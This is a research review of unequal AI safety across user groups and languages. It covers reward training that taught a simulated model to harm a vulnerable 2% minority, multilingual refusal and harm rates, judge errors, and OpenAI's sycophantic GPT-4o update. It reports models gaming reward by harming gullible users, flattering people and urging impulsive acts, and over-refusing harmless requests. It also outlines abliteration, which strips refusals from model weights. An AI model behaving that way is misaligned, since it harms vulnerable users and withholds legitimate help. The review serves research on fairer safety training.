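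Standard tests also failed to detect the harm. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety data improved the scores of models that still harmed vulnerable users.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The training method may also have magnified the minority's influence. If a group with 2% of the conversations always gave the highest ratings, it could supply up to 32% of the examples in the top-rated sixteenth. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can concentrate harm in this way, but weak evidence of how often this happens in practice.

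### What an averaged constraint would have changed

This training maximised reward with no constraint on harm, so the experiment shows how training can push a model to harm a small group, not how a safety constraint fails. In the exact solution of the constrained problem, a prompt's reward directly affects the response, but its frequency does not. Vulnerable users gave more reward for harmful replies, so a model that could recognise them could earn more reward by harming them, however rare they were.

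An averaged constraint might not have stopped the model from harming the vulnerable 2% of users. If harmful replies to them have a cost of +5 and safe replies to everyone else have a cost of −10, safety compensation brings the mean to −9.7, well within Safe RLHF's limits. If each reply were instead marked only as harmful or not, a 1% limit on harmful replies would still let the model harm half of the vulnerable users.

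Any constraint would also need a cost model that can detect this kind of harm. For milder problems such as overeating and overspending, the judge in Williams and colleagues' experiment rated encouragement as harmful only when it had information showing that the user was gullible. A cost model given the reply but not the notes about the user could therefore score harmful advice as safe.

### Fitting the preferences of several groups

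Vulnerable users suffered because the model could distinguish them from other users, but a minority can also lose out because a model can't distinguish between users. Suppose ten people always prefer response A for every one who always prefers response B. A reward model fitted to their pooled choices gives A a 91% chance of being preferred, so it ranks A first for everyone.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested this with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. They trained one reward model on both groups' choices, mixed in different proportions, and measured how often it predicted each group's choices correctly. The last column of the table gives the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training users.

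| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model's accuracy for the minority is worse than chance, yet its weighted average accuracy is slightly higher than when the groups are the same size.

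Chakraborty and colleagues sort annotators into groups by their choices and fit a separate reward model to each group. At each training step, they then improve the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest reward. In a small test with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of simulated users wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long text, while the new method produced text that was both positive and short.

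In a larger test, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B. For one pair of groups, the new method won 57.8% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 55.6% of those judged by the minority's. A single reward model trained on a 6:1 mix won 58.1% and 46.7%, respectively. Compared with the single reward model, the new method raised the minority's win rate by about 9 points and lowered the majority's by 0.3.

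This comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because its own reward models appear to have been trained on data from evenly split users. The second group's gain over a single reward model trained on an even split was 2.9 points for this pair, and 8 and 2 points for two other pairs. The test had only 50 prompts, so chance could easily move a win rate by 7 points. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less computationally demanding way to combine models trained for different preferences, lists unstable training and the computation needed for several reward models among the method's practical drawbacks.

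Ramesh and colleagues avoid the problem of anonymous users by adding the group's identity to each prompt. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The model had to prefer a given country's most popular answer to another answer chosen at random. Over five runs, their version of Group DRO improved loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries. It did so by moving weight away from three countries that were already doing well, so any drop in performance would fall on them.

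The second and fifth groups were the two countries whose weights increased. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. A group can therefore do badly because its answers are hard to learn, even if it isn't small. Ramesh and colleagues tested size and difficulty separately in synthetic experiments. Weighting examples by the inverse of group size worked almost as well as their method when groups differed only in size. It had no effect when groups were equal in size but differed in difficulty, while their method still reduced the worst group's loss.

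#### Methods that don't need named groups

In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) let the algorithm find the groups. A classifier divides the conversations into two groups so that the gap between their average rewards is as large as possible. Training then raises the overall average reward while penalising that gap. It also lets the model move further from its starting point on conversations that are hard to improve than on easy ones.

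The researchers trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies, and the gap between the two inferred groups narrowed. On prompts meant to provoke harm, GPT-4 rated the new model better than one trained with ordinary RLHF in 40.4% of comparisons and worse in 25.9%, with the rest tied. Without the group penalty, the figures were 31.1% and 30.1%, so the penalty seems to account for most of the advantage. But the new model only tied with direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

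The inferred groups are easy and hard conversations, and either could contain people of every kind. Penalising the gap between the groups also creates an incentive to narrow it by making results worse for the better-off group, although training to raise average reward works against this.

Xu and colleagues use no groups. The KL version of their robust DPO weights each training example in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ puts more of the weight on high-loss examples. At τ = 0.1, an example whose loss is 0.2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times its weight.

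In one test, GPT-2 was trained on a preference mixture of 90% fear and 10% anger, then evaluated as the mixture shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO outperformed the robust versions near the training mixture but did much worse far from it, while the robust versions stayed stable. Robust training therefore gave worse results for people whose preferences matched the training data.

On general tests of Llama-3.1-8B, the KL version with τ = 0.005 raised the scores for following instructions from 0.62 to 0.72 and for mathematics from 0.03 to 0.24, but lowered the score for multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.34. These tests measure skills and don't directly measure who benefits.

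### Why fitting preferences doesn't limit harm

All four methods try to give people more of what they prefer. This can conflict with protecting them, as the therapy experiment shows. Suppose vulnerable users rate safe advice at 4 out of 10 and harmful encouragement at 9, while everyone else rates safe advice at 8. A rule that helps the least satisfied group would favor the vulnerable users and push the model towards encouraging their harmful habits. A harm limit for that group would push the model away from such encouragement if someone other than the user judged what counts as harm.

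Even when the preferences concern safety, equal fit doesn't ensure low harm, because two groups can have equal losses when the model serves both badly. The four experiments show that training can change how much weight a model gives each group, sometimes with little decline in results for the majority, but none of them sets a maximum level of harm for any group.

### Reweighting dialects and languages in safety training

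The most direct comparison of an average with a worst-group rule in safety training uses a filter rather than a chatbot. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) trained a small language model to recognise harmful requests to an image generator. They took 4,616 prompts in Standard American English, about half of them harmful, and used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. They then varied the mix of dialects while keeping the training set the same size.

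They compared three ways of training on the same unbalanced data. The first minimised the average loss. The second did the same but drew equal numbers of examples, on average, from 12 groups, one for each combination of dialect and harmful or harmless label. The third was Group DRO with the same 12 groups. The table gives averages over ten runs, and its last column shows the average gap in false alarms between the other dialects and Standard American English.

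| Standard American English in training | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy (± standard deviation) | Gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Average loss | 95.0% | 68.2% ± 17.3 | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% | Average loss | 97.7% | 84.6% ± 19.7 | 5.2 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 98.7% | 90.8% ± 16.6 | 3.0 points |
| 99.5% | Group DRO | 98.7% | 91.5% ± 17.2 | 2.9 points |
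| 99% | Average loss | 99.95% | 99.5% ± 1.0 | 0.1 points |
| 99% | Balanced sampling | 99.9% | 99.7% ± 0.4 | 0.1 points |
| 99% | Group DRO | 99.99% | 99.9% ± 0.2 | 0.02 points |
| Equal shares | Average loss | 100.0% | 99.95% ± 0.1 | 0.0 points |

With no examples of the other dialects, the filter was 95% accurate overall but only 68% accurate for its worst group. Kim and colleagues conclude that balanced sampling accounts for most of the improvement and that the worst-group rule adds little. The difference between those two methods is much smaller than the variation between runs, but so is the difference between balanced sampling and ordinary training. With ten runs, either difference could be due to chance.

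The effect of adding data is much clearer. The training set contained about 4,150 prompts, so moving from 99.5% to 99% Standard American English meant having about 42 prompts in other dialects instead of 21. Those roughly 21 extra prompts raised worst-group accuracy above 99% with all three methods. No group did worse, and overall accuracy rose.

The task was probably too easy to reveal a trade-off, since the filter could classify almost every prompt correctly. The dialect prompts used for training and testing were machine translations produced by the same process. Almost all of the filter's unequal errors were false alarms on harmless prompts, so the experiment shows how to reduce unfair blocking but doesn't test whether reweighting prevents harmful responses.

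For chatbots, the largest recent attempt adds more languages instead of changing the training rule. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) made templates from 2,500 harmful English prompts by replacing the dangerous terms with blanks. They translated the templates into 43 other languages and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless terms, including local organisations and events. This produced 1.8 million prompts. For testing, they set aside the prompts derived from 500 of the originals.

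They fine-tuned several open models on a mix of refusals, helpful answers and general training data, then applied DPO. The next table compares four models before and after both stages. An attack succeeds if the model complies unsafely with a harmful prompt. The attacks and harmless requests cover 60 languages and come from a separate set of prompts. The maths scores come from GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems.

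| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Attacks became much less successful, but every model got worse at maths, and Olmo refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. The refusal figures may be somewhat too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that better general training data might reduce the loss in maths.

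Safety improved almost as much in languages absent from training as in those included. This is encouraging for speakers of languages left out of training, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the gain came from covering more languages and how much from more varied safety data.

The improvement is also an average over languages. If all 60 languages count equally, an average attack rate of 2.9% could include one language in which every attack succeeds, since that language would add 1.7 points to the average. Training on equal numbers of prompts in each language wouldn't rule out a high rate in one language either. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes its training prompts from a dataset with equal numbers in ten languages. By the t/p bound, a 1% limit on the average across those ten would still allow a harm rate of 10% in any one of them.

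Another approach, by Zhao and colleagues, aims to reduce the differences in a model's behaviour between languages with a lot of training data, such as English, and languages with little, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026). *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the method works with the gap between the rewards of safe and unsafe responses, and that it consistently beat ordinary RLHF and DPO on safety tests across languages. This comes close to equalising safety itself, but the standard is relative, so if the model is unsafe in English, matching English leaves it unsafe in the other languages too.

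*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each language as a separate task so that a model can adapt to a new language from few examples. The goal is again to fit preferences.

### Harm limits for separate groups

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to train a language model under a separate harm limit for each language or group of users. The successors to Safe RLHF listed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) change the kind of guarantee or the training algorithm, but none divides users into groups. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each constrained goal, not for each group of users.

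The nearest experiment is in *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text with one multiplier for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. It divides prompts by what they ask for, and not by who sends them, but it reveals a problem that any group limit would also face. A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. On harmful prompts the reward in this experiment is

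r = 1 − (1 + λ)·p,

where p is the estimated probability that the response is harmful. Suppose two responses have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. With λ = 0 their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, and with λ = 9 they are −1 and −5. After the division, both pairs become +1 and −1. The multiplier has made harm ten times as costly and training has not changed at all.

A developer who gave language C its own multiplier could have the same problem. If the reward also included helpfulness, a higher multiplier would still change which responses to a prompt scored best, but it wouldn't make prompts in C count for more than other prompts. *Safety as a Budget* solves this by leaving out the division, so a higher multiplier produces a larger update.

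Researchers therefore already have most of what they would need for an experiment with group limits. Diana and colleagues' rule provides a multiplier for each group, and Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts come in harmful and harmless versions, so a researcher could limit both harm and needless refusals in each of 44 languages. The hardest part to obtain is a cost model that scores responses equally well in all of them.

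## Safety tests of the same models in many languages

Researchers can measure how evenly a model protects its users by sending it the same harmful requests in several languages and comparing the responses. In 2023, several teams found that chatbots were less safe in languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Swahili, than in English. In recent tests, the least safe language differs from model to model and is sometimes English.

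### Averages and worst languages

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reexamines the harmlessness scores of several early chatbots in ten languages, comparing each model's average with its lowest score. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2 out of 100) but a lower minimum (62.6 in Bengali, against 70.1 in Japanese). Vicuna, an open model, scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. Llama 2's average covered only eight languages because it had no scores for Arabic and Bengali, two of the languages in which Vicuna did badly.

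The same problem appears in newer models. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, sent four open models 315 harmful prompts in each of six languages. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4.1 judged unsafe, and the last column gives the average with all languages weighted equally.

| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
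| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.9% | 12.7% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 12.7% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.4% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.7% | 3.5% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 6.7% | 7.0% |

English is the safest language only for Llama. Vietnamese has or shares the highest rate for three of the models, but Korean is the worst language for Qwen3. Thai has fewer resources than most of the others, yet it is the safest language for Gemma and is tied for safest for Qwen2.5. Some of these differences are small. Gemma's gap between English and Vietnamese is nine responses and could easily be chance, while Llama's is 26, which is too large for chance to explain easily.

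The weight given to each language determines how much of Llama's gap shows in the average. If 95% of the prompts were in English and 1% in each of the other languages, Llama's average would fall from 12.3% to 8.2%. The model would then pass a 10% limit, although its rate in Vietnamese is 16.2%.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran a much larger test on 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly smaller or faster versions. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration gave ten responses to each of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses on a scale from clear refusal to full compliance.

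English had the highest rate of unsafe responses in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Grok's configurations gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts on average, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models showed the older pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

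Counting configurations makes the evidence look broader than it is, because one model behaves similarly at all its settings. With one setting per model, English was the worst language for six of the 16 models. A model that does worst in English isn't necessarily dangerous, since DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts from another dataset, which shares four languages with the first. English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight OpenAI configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations. So the reversal appears in both datasets, but a model's worst language depends on the test prompts as well as on the model.

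Grok was safest in Bengali of all ten languages, so a developer who assumed that rare languages were always the least safe would have mistakenly given Bengali extra weight in training. Group DRO would not have done this, because it sets its weights from measured losses. If a model is least safe in English, an average dominated by English prompts overstates the danger to speakers of other languages.

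Government testers found a similar disagreement between models. In January 2026, safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and several other places published a joint test of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models attempted 156 tasks in English and in eight other languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others gave the agent a chance to leak sensitive information. Averaged over both models, the pass rate was about 40% in English, slightly higher than in the other languages, but only Model A, the larger model, did better in English.

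This test is weaker evidence than its official backing might suggest. It used a single run, and with 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% (Model A's average) has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, because an agent failed a harmless task if it couldn't complete it. This happened in about 30% of cases in English.

The same network of institutes had earlier tested two chatbots, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of acceptable responses in every language was within about 10 to 15 points of the share in English. English was slightly ahead overall, but on privacy it trailed the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up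 to 31 points on the same type of harm. A ranking of languages by safety therefore applies only to a specific model and type of harm.

### Differences within a language

A single rate for each language is still an average over prompts. To look beneath it, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. In their version, the probability of a safe response is

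σ(a·[(ability + adjustment) − (hardness + difficulty + gap)]),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Ability is the model's general tendency to respond safely, and the adjustment is how far that changes in a given language. Hardness measures how difficult the prompt is to handle safely in English. Difficulty applies to every prompt in a language, while the gap applies to one prompt in one language. The factor a describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, the adjustment, difficulty and gap are all zero.

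Suppose that a is 2 and that a model's ability exceeds a prompt's hardness by 1. The model then responds safely to the prompt in English 88% of the time. If another language is no harder in general but this prompt has a gap of 1.5 in that language, the probability falls to 27%. If the other prompts had no gap, the drop would barely change the language's average.

The data contain many gaps of this kind. Language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in these gaps, and the rest was specific to the prompt. Among the prompts that Zhang and colleagues had not used to fix their scale, 44% were harder in Javanese than in English after allowing for each language's general difficulty, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other languages. The gaps tended to be largest for prompts about physical crimes such as theft and smaller for prompts about discrimination.

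Language alone barely predicted whether a response would be safe. Predictions from each language's overall safety rate ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The full model did so 94% of the time. A worst-group constraint with one limit per language would therefore miss most of the variation in safety.

Responses also varied more from one attempt to the next in languages with little training data. A test that draws one response per prompt is less reliable in those languages, and a user who repeats a refused request may be more likely to get a different answer.

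*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) measures consistency across languages more directly. Its 500 prompts cover matters such as caste, religion, health and politics in South Asia, and a quarter of them are harmless. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Urdu. Ten models gave 60,000 responses, and GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's responses to the 12 versions of a prompt all got the same label only 12.8% of the time.

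That figure makes the models look less consistent than they are. If each version independently got a model's usual label about 84% of the time, all 12 would match in roughly 13% of cases. A change from "safe" to "refusal" also counts as a mismatch, although neither response is harmful. Each model responded only once to each version, so some mismatches come from chance rather than language. On a less strict measure of consistency, the models scored between 58% for Mistral-7B and 85% for Grok-3.

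Consistency is also a poor goal by itself. Qwen 1.5, an older small model, had the most even results of the ten models. Its share of safe responses had a standard deviation of only 4 points across languages. But under 5% of its responses were safe, and half were unsafe. Cohere's Command A had a standard deviation of 14 points, yet 59% of its responses were safe and 13% were unsafe. Command A was less even, but on average it protected speakers of the 12 languages better.

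### Protection and usefulness

Safety training can also make a model less useful, and this loss can fall unevenly. To measure it, Yoon and colleagues compared each of their four models with a version that had most of its refusals removed. The technique, called abliteration, finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing, then alters the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction. It needs no further training and leaves most other abilities intact.

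Both versions then answered harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and GPT-5-mini picked the more helpful answer. Yoon and colleagues call the abliterated version's win rate the Safety Cost, though it measures lost usefulness, not harm. The second column of figures averages over Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Qwen3 ran without its optional reasoning step.

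| Model | Win rate of abliterated version, English | Other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 points |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-English users consistently lose more usefulness. The table supports this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. A win rate below 50% means that the judge preferred the safety-trained version, so Gemma's safety training didn't make it less useful on average than the abliterated version in any of these languages, though its advantage was much smaller outside English.

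The disparity for Gemma and Qwen2.5 held up under several checks. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of answers of similar length, it shrank by about 30%, to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. On harmless questions, it fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and vanished for Qwen2.5. Refusals explained most of the disparity on the prompts closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. On the others, the safety-trained models usually answered, but with less detail or fewer practical steps.

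Some groups got both less protection and a larger loss of usefulness. Yoon and colleagues define the protection from safety training as the difference between the unsafe rates of the two versions. By their reported rates, nine of the 20 combinations of model and non-English language had less protection than English and a larger loss. Four of the nine are for Gemma, where protection differed from English by only three to seven of the 315 prompts. The evidence is stronger for Llama in Vietnamese and Arabic, where safety training lowered the unsafe rate by about 18 to 19 percentage points, compared with 23 in English.

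A model can refuse clearly harmless requests in one language far more often than its safety score would suggest. In *IndicSafe*, Mistral-7B refused 62% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. A test that counts every refusal as safe would raise the model's score for these refusals.

### When the judge is worse in some languages

Tests of this size depend on language models as judges, and a judge's mistakes can create or hide a gap between languages. If h is the true harm rate, s the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

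measured harm rate = h·s + (1 − h)·f.

The next table applies this to three invented languages. Its last column gives the share of responses that the judge mislabels.

| Language | True harm rate | Harmful responses caught | False alarms | Measured harm rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 90% | 1% | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Y | 9% | 50% | 1% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Z | 5% | 90% | 5% | 9.3% | 5.3% |

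Speakers of Y get nearly twice as many harmful responses as speakers of X, but the measured rates for the two languages are almost the same. Z appears the least safe language, although it is exactly as safe as X. A tester can't tell a lenient judge from a strict one by the disagreement rate, which is nearly equal for Y and Z. To correct the measured rates, the tester would need human checks that estimate s and f separately in each language.

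Real judges differ between languages by at least this much. In the chatbot exercise, the automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, and 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili. The amount of training data can't explain this ranking, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili.

Vij and colleagues found that disagreement most often arose from responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these responses because of the warning. Annotators noticed such responses in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, among others. A judge with the same weakness in every language will understate harm most in the languages where models most often respond this way.

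Disagreement was higher in the test of agents, at 15% to 36% for one judge and 23% to 41% for the other, which officially supports only English. It was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. Both exercises took their published safety rates from the human annotators, so the judges' errors didn't distort those rates. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, which weakens the human verdicts.

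*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts on the same responses in different languages. The researchers machine-translated 356 English prompts and their responses into five languages and asked six models to judge every version, so any change in a model's verdict came from the judge or from translation errors. On responses that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched across languages only 80% of the time.

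Other judges' verdicts matched across languages more often, but in many cases this was because the judges rated almost everything the same way. GPT-4o-mini gave identical safety verdicts to all versions of the advice. Command A's verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but their agreement score was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rarely departed from its usual verdict, and when it did so in one language, it seldom did so in the others. Judges were generally more consistent on overtly violent material.

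*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites earlier research that found judges tend to give more lenient ratings in languages with fewer resources. This is the error most likely to hide harm to small groups. A developer can't avoid it just by choosing a judge that knows the language. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that, across four languages, the best safety judge in one wasn't necessarily the best in another. One model, Tiny-Aya, did best on a test of general knowledge in Korean but worst at judging safety in that language.

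Reports on LLM judges, like reports on models, often make the mistake of giving one figure for all languages together. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes several studies that report judges' reliability this way.

Zhang and colleagues did report their judge's reliability by language, but from small samples. Two people checked 30 of GPT-5.2's judgments in each language, and in Swahili both agreed with it every time. If six of those 30 responses were harmful, a judge that misses almost 40% of harmful Swahili responses would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six. In a larger comparison, three automated judges did not all agree on 16% of responses in Javanese, compared with 9.5% in English and 7.3% in Italian. Most of the models had unsafe rates lower than that, so for them a gap of a few points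 between languages could come from the judge.

Grok's higher rate in English is harder to explain by the judge's leniency. For leniency alone to produce the difference between 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, the judge would have to miss 44% of the harmful Bengali responses that it would have caught in English. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from the configurations that were worst in English. They found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the other languages, which matched the judge's results.

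### What causes the gaps

Most of these tests began with English prompts, and poor translation seems to explain some of the most extreme gaps between languages but little of the general pattern. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and 11% had noticeable problems or worse. One Bengali translation turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming it up, and the judge still marked 57% of the responses unsafe. But across all prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps.

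A good translation can also change how harmful a request is. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to American institutions, and others sounded less threatening in the new language. In the chatbot exercise, Canadian annotators pointed out that one prompt meant to test copyright violations concerned a poem whose copyright had expired in Canada.

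A model that is weak in a language may be less safe because it fails to recognise a harmful request, or look safer because it fails to write a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages than in English only because it didn't understand them. It failed to understand about 4% of Javanese prompts and a smaller share of Swahili and Bengali ones. After they removed these cases, the unsafe rate was still 6 to 10 points higher in English than in the other three languages.

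The abliterated models, which had their refusals removed, give a rough idea of how much safety training contributes. Abliterated Llama had unsafe rates between 30% and 35% in all six languages, whereas the normal version's rate was twice as high in Vietnamese as in English. This suggests that the gap comes mainly from uneven safety training and not from a greater ability to give harmful answers in Vietnamese. However, the other three models reached unsafe rates of 60% to 85% after abliteration, so Llama probably kept some of its safety training, which makes the comparison imperfect.

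Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 60,000 examples, balanced across six languages. One copy also got 20,000 safety examples in English, and the other got 20,000 examples unrelated to safety. The copy without safety training won 57.9% of comparisons on usefulness in English but 41.6% on average in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. English safety data therefore reduced usefulness mainly in English. It may also have protected English speakers more, but the experiment compared only usefulness, not harm. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, safety also improved in languages left out of training.

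An English-heavy training mix can't be the whole explanation either, because models aren't always safest in the languages with the most data. English was the worst language for more than a third of Zhang and colleagues' configurations. They can't explain this in terms of the model's internal workings, but one possibility they raise is that developers balance helpfulness and safety differently.

None of these tests shows that an averaged constraint caused a gap, because none of them varied the training rule. The commercial models differ in their data, size and training methods, and outsiders can see only their responses. To isolate the effect of averaging, researchers could train one copy of a model with a separate limit for each language and another copy with a single overall limit. People would also have to check the judge's errors in every language, because a judge that misses unsafe responses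 could make a model look safer than it is.

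## Records of harm to small groups of users in deployed chatbots

Researchers chose the prompts for the language tests, so the results don't measure how often real users encounter the same failures. The companies that run chatbots could measure this, but they publish little about it. Most of the published figures come from OpenAI, which in 2025 explained a failed update to ChatGPT and estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis.

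### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

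OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. This GPT‑4o update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

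The update had passed most of its checks. Results generally looked good both in tests on fixed sets of prompts, which covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judged the A/B test by aggregate ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

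OpenAI also has experts chat with each new model, and some said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and user trials over the experts.

The experts' warning may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Employees said trial users were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that version too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and staff set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says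 nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. But the version it restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

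### How far averaging explains the failure

Averaging over users explains part of what happened. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of all its users showed signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 100,000 people would have included about 70 such users. If the update had turned all 70 from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall satisfaction would have fallen by only 0.07 percentage points.

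But separate results for those 70 people might have looked good too. Like the simulated vulnerable users in the therapy experiment, they may have liked a chatbot that confirmed their beliefs and come back to it every day. If so, a worst-group rule based on ratings or return visits wouldn't have protected them.

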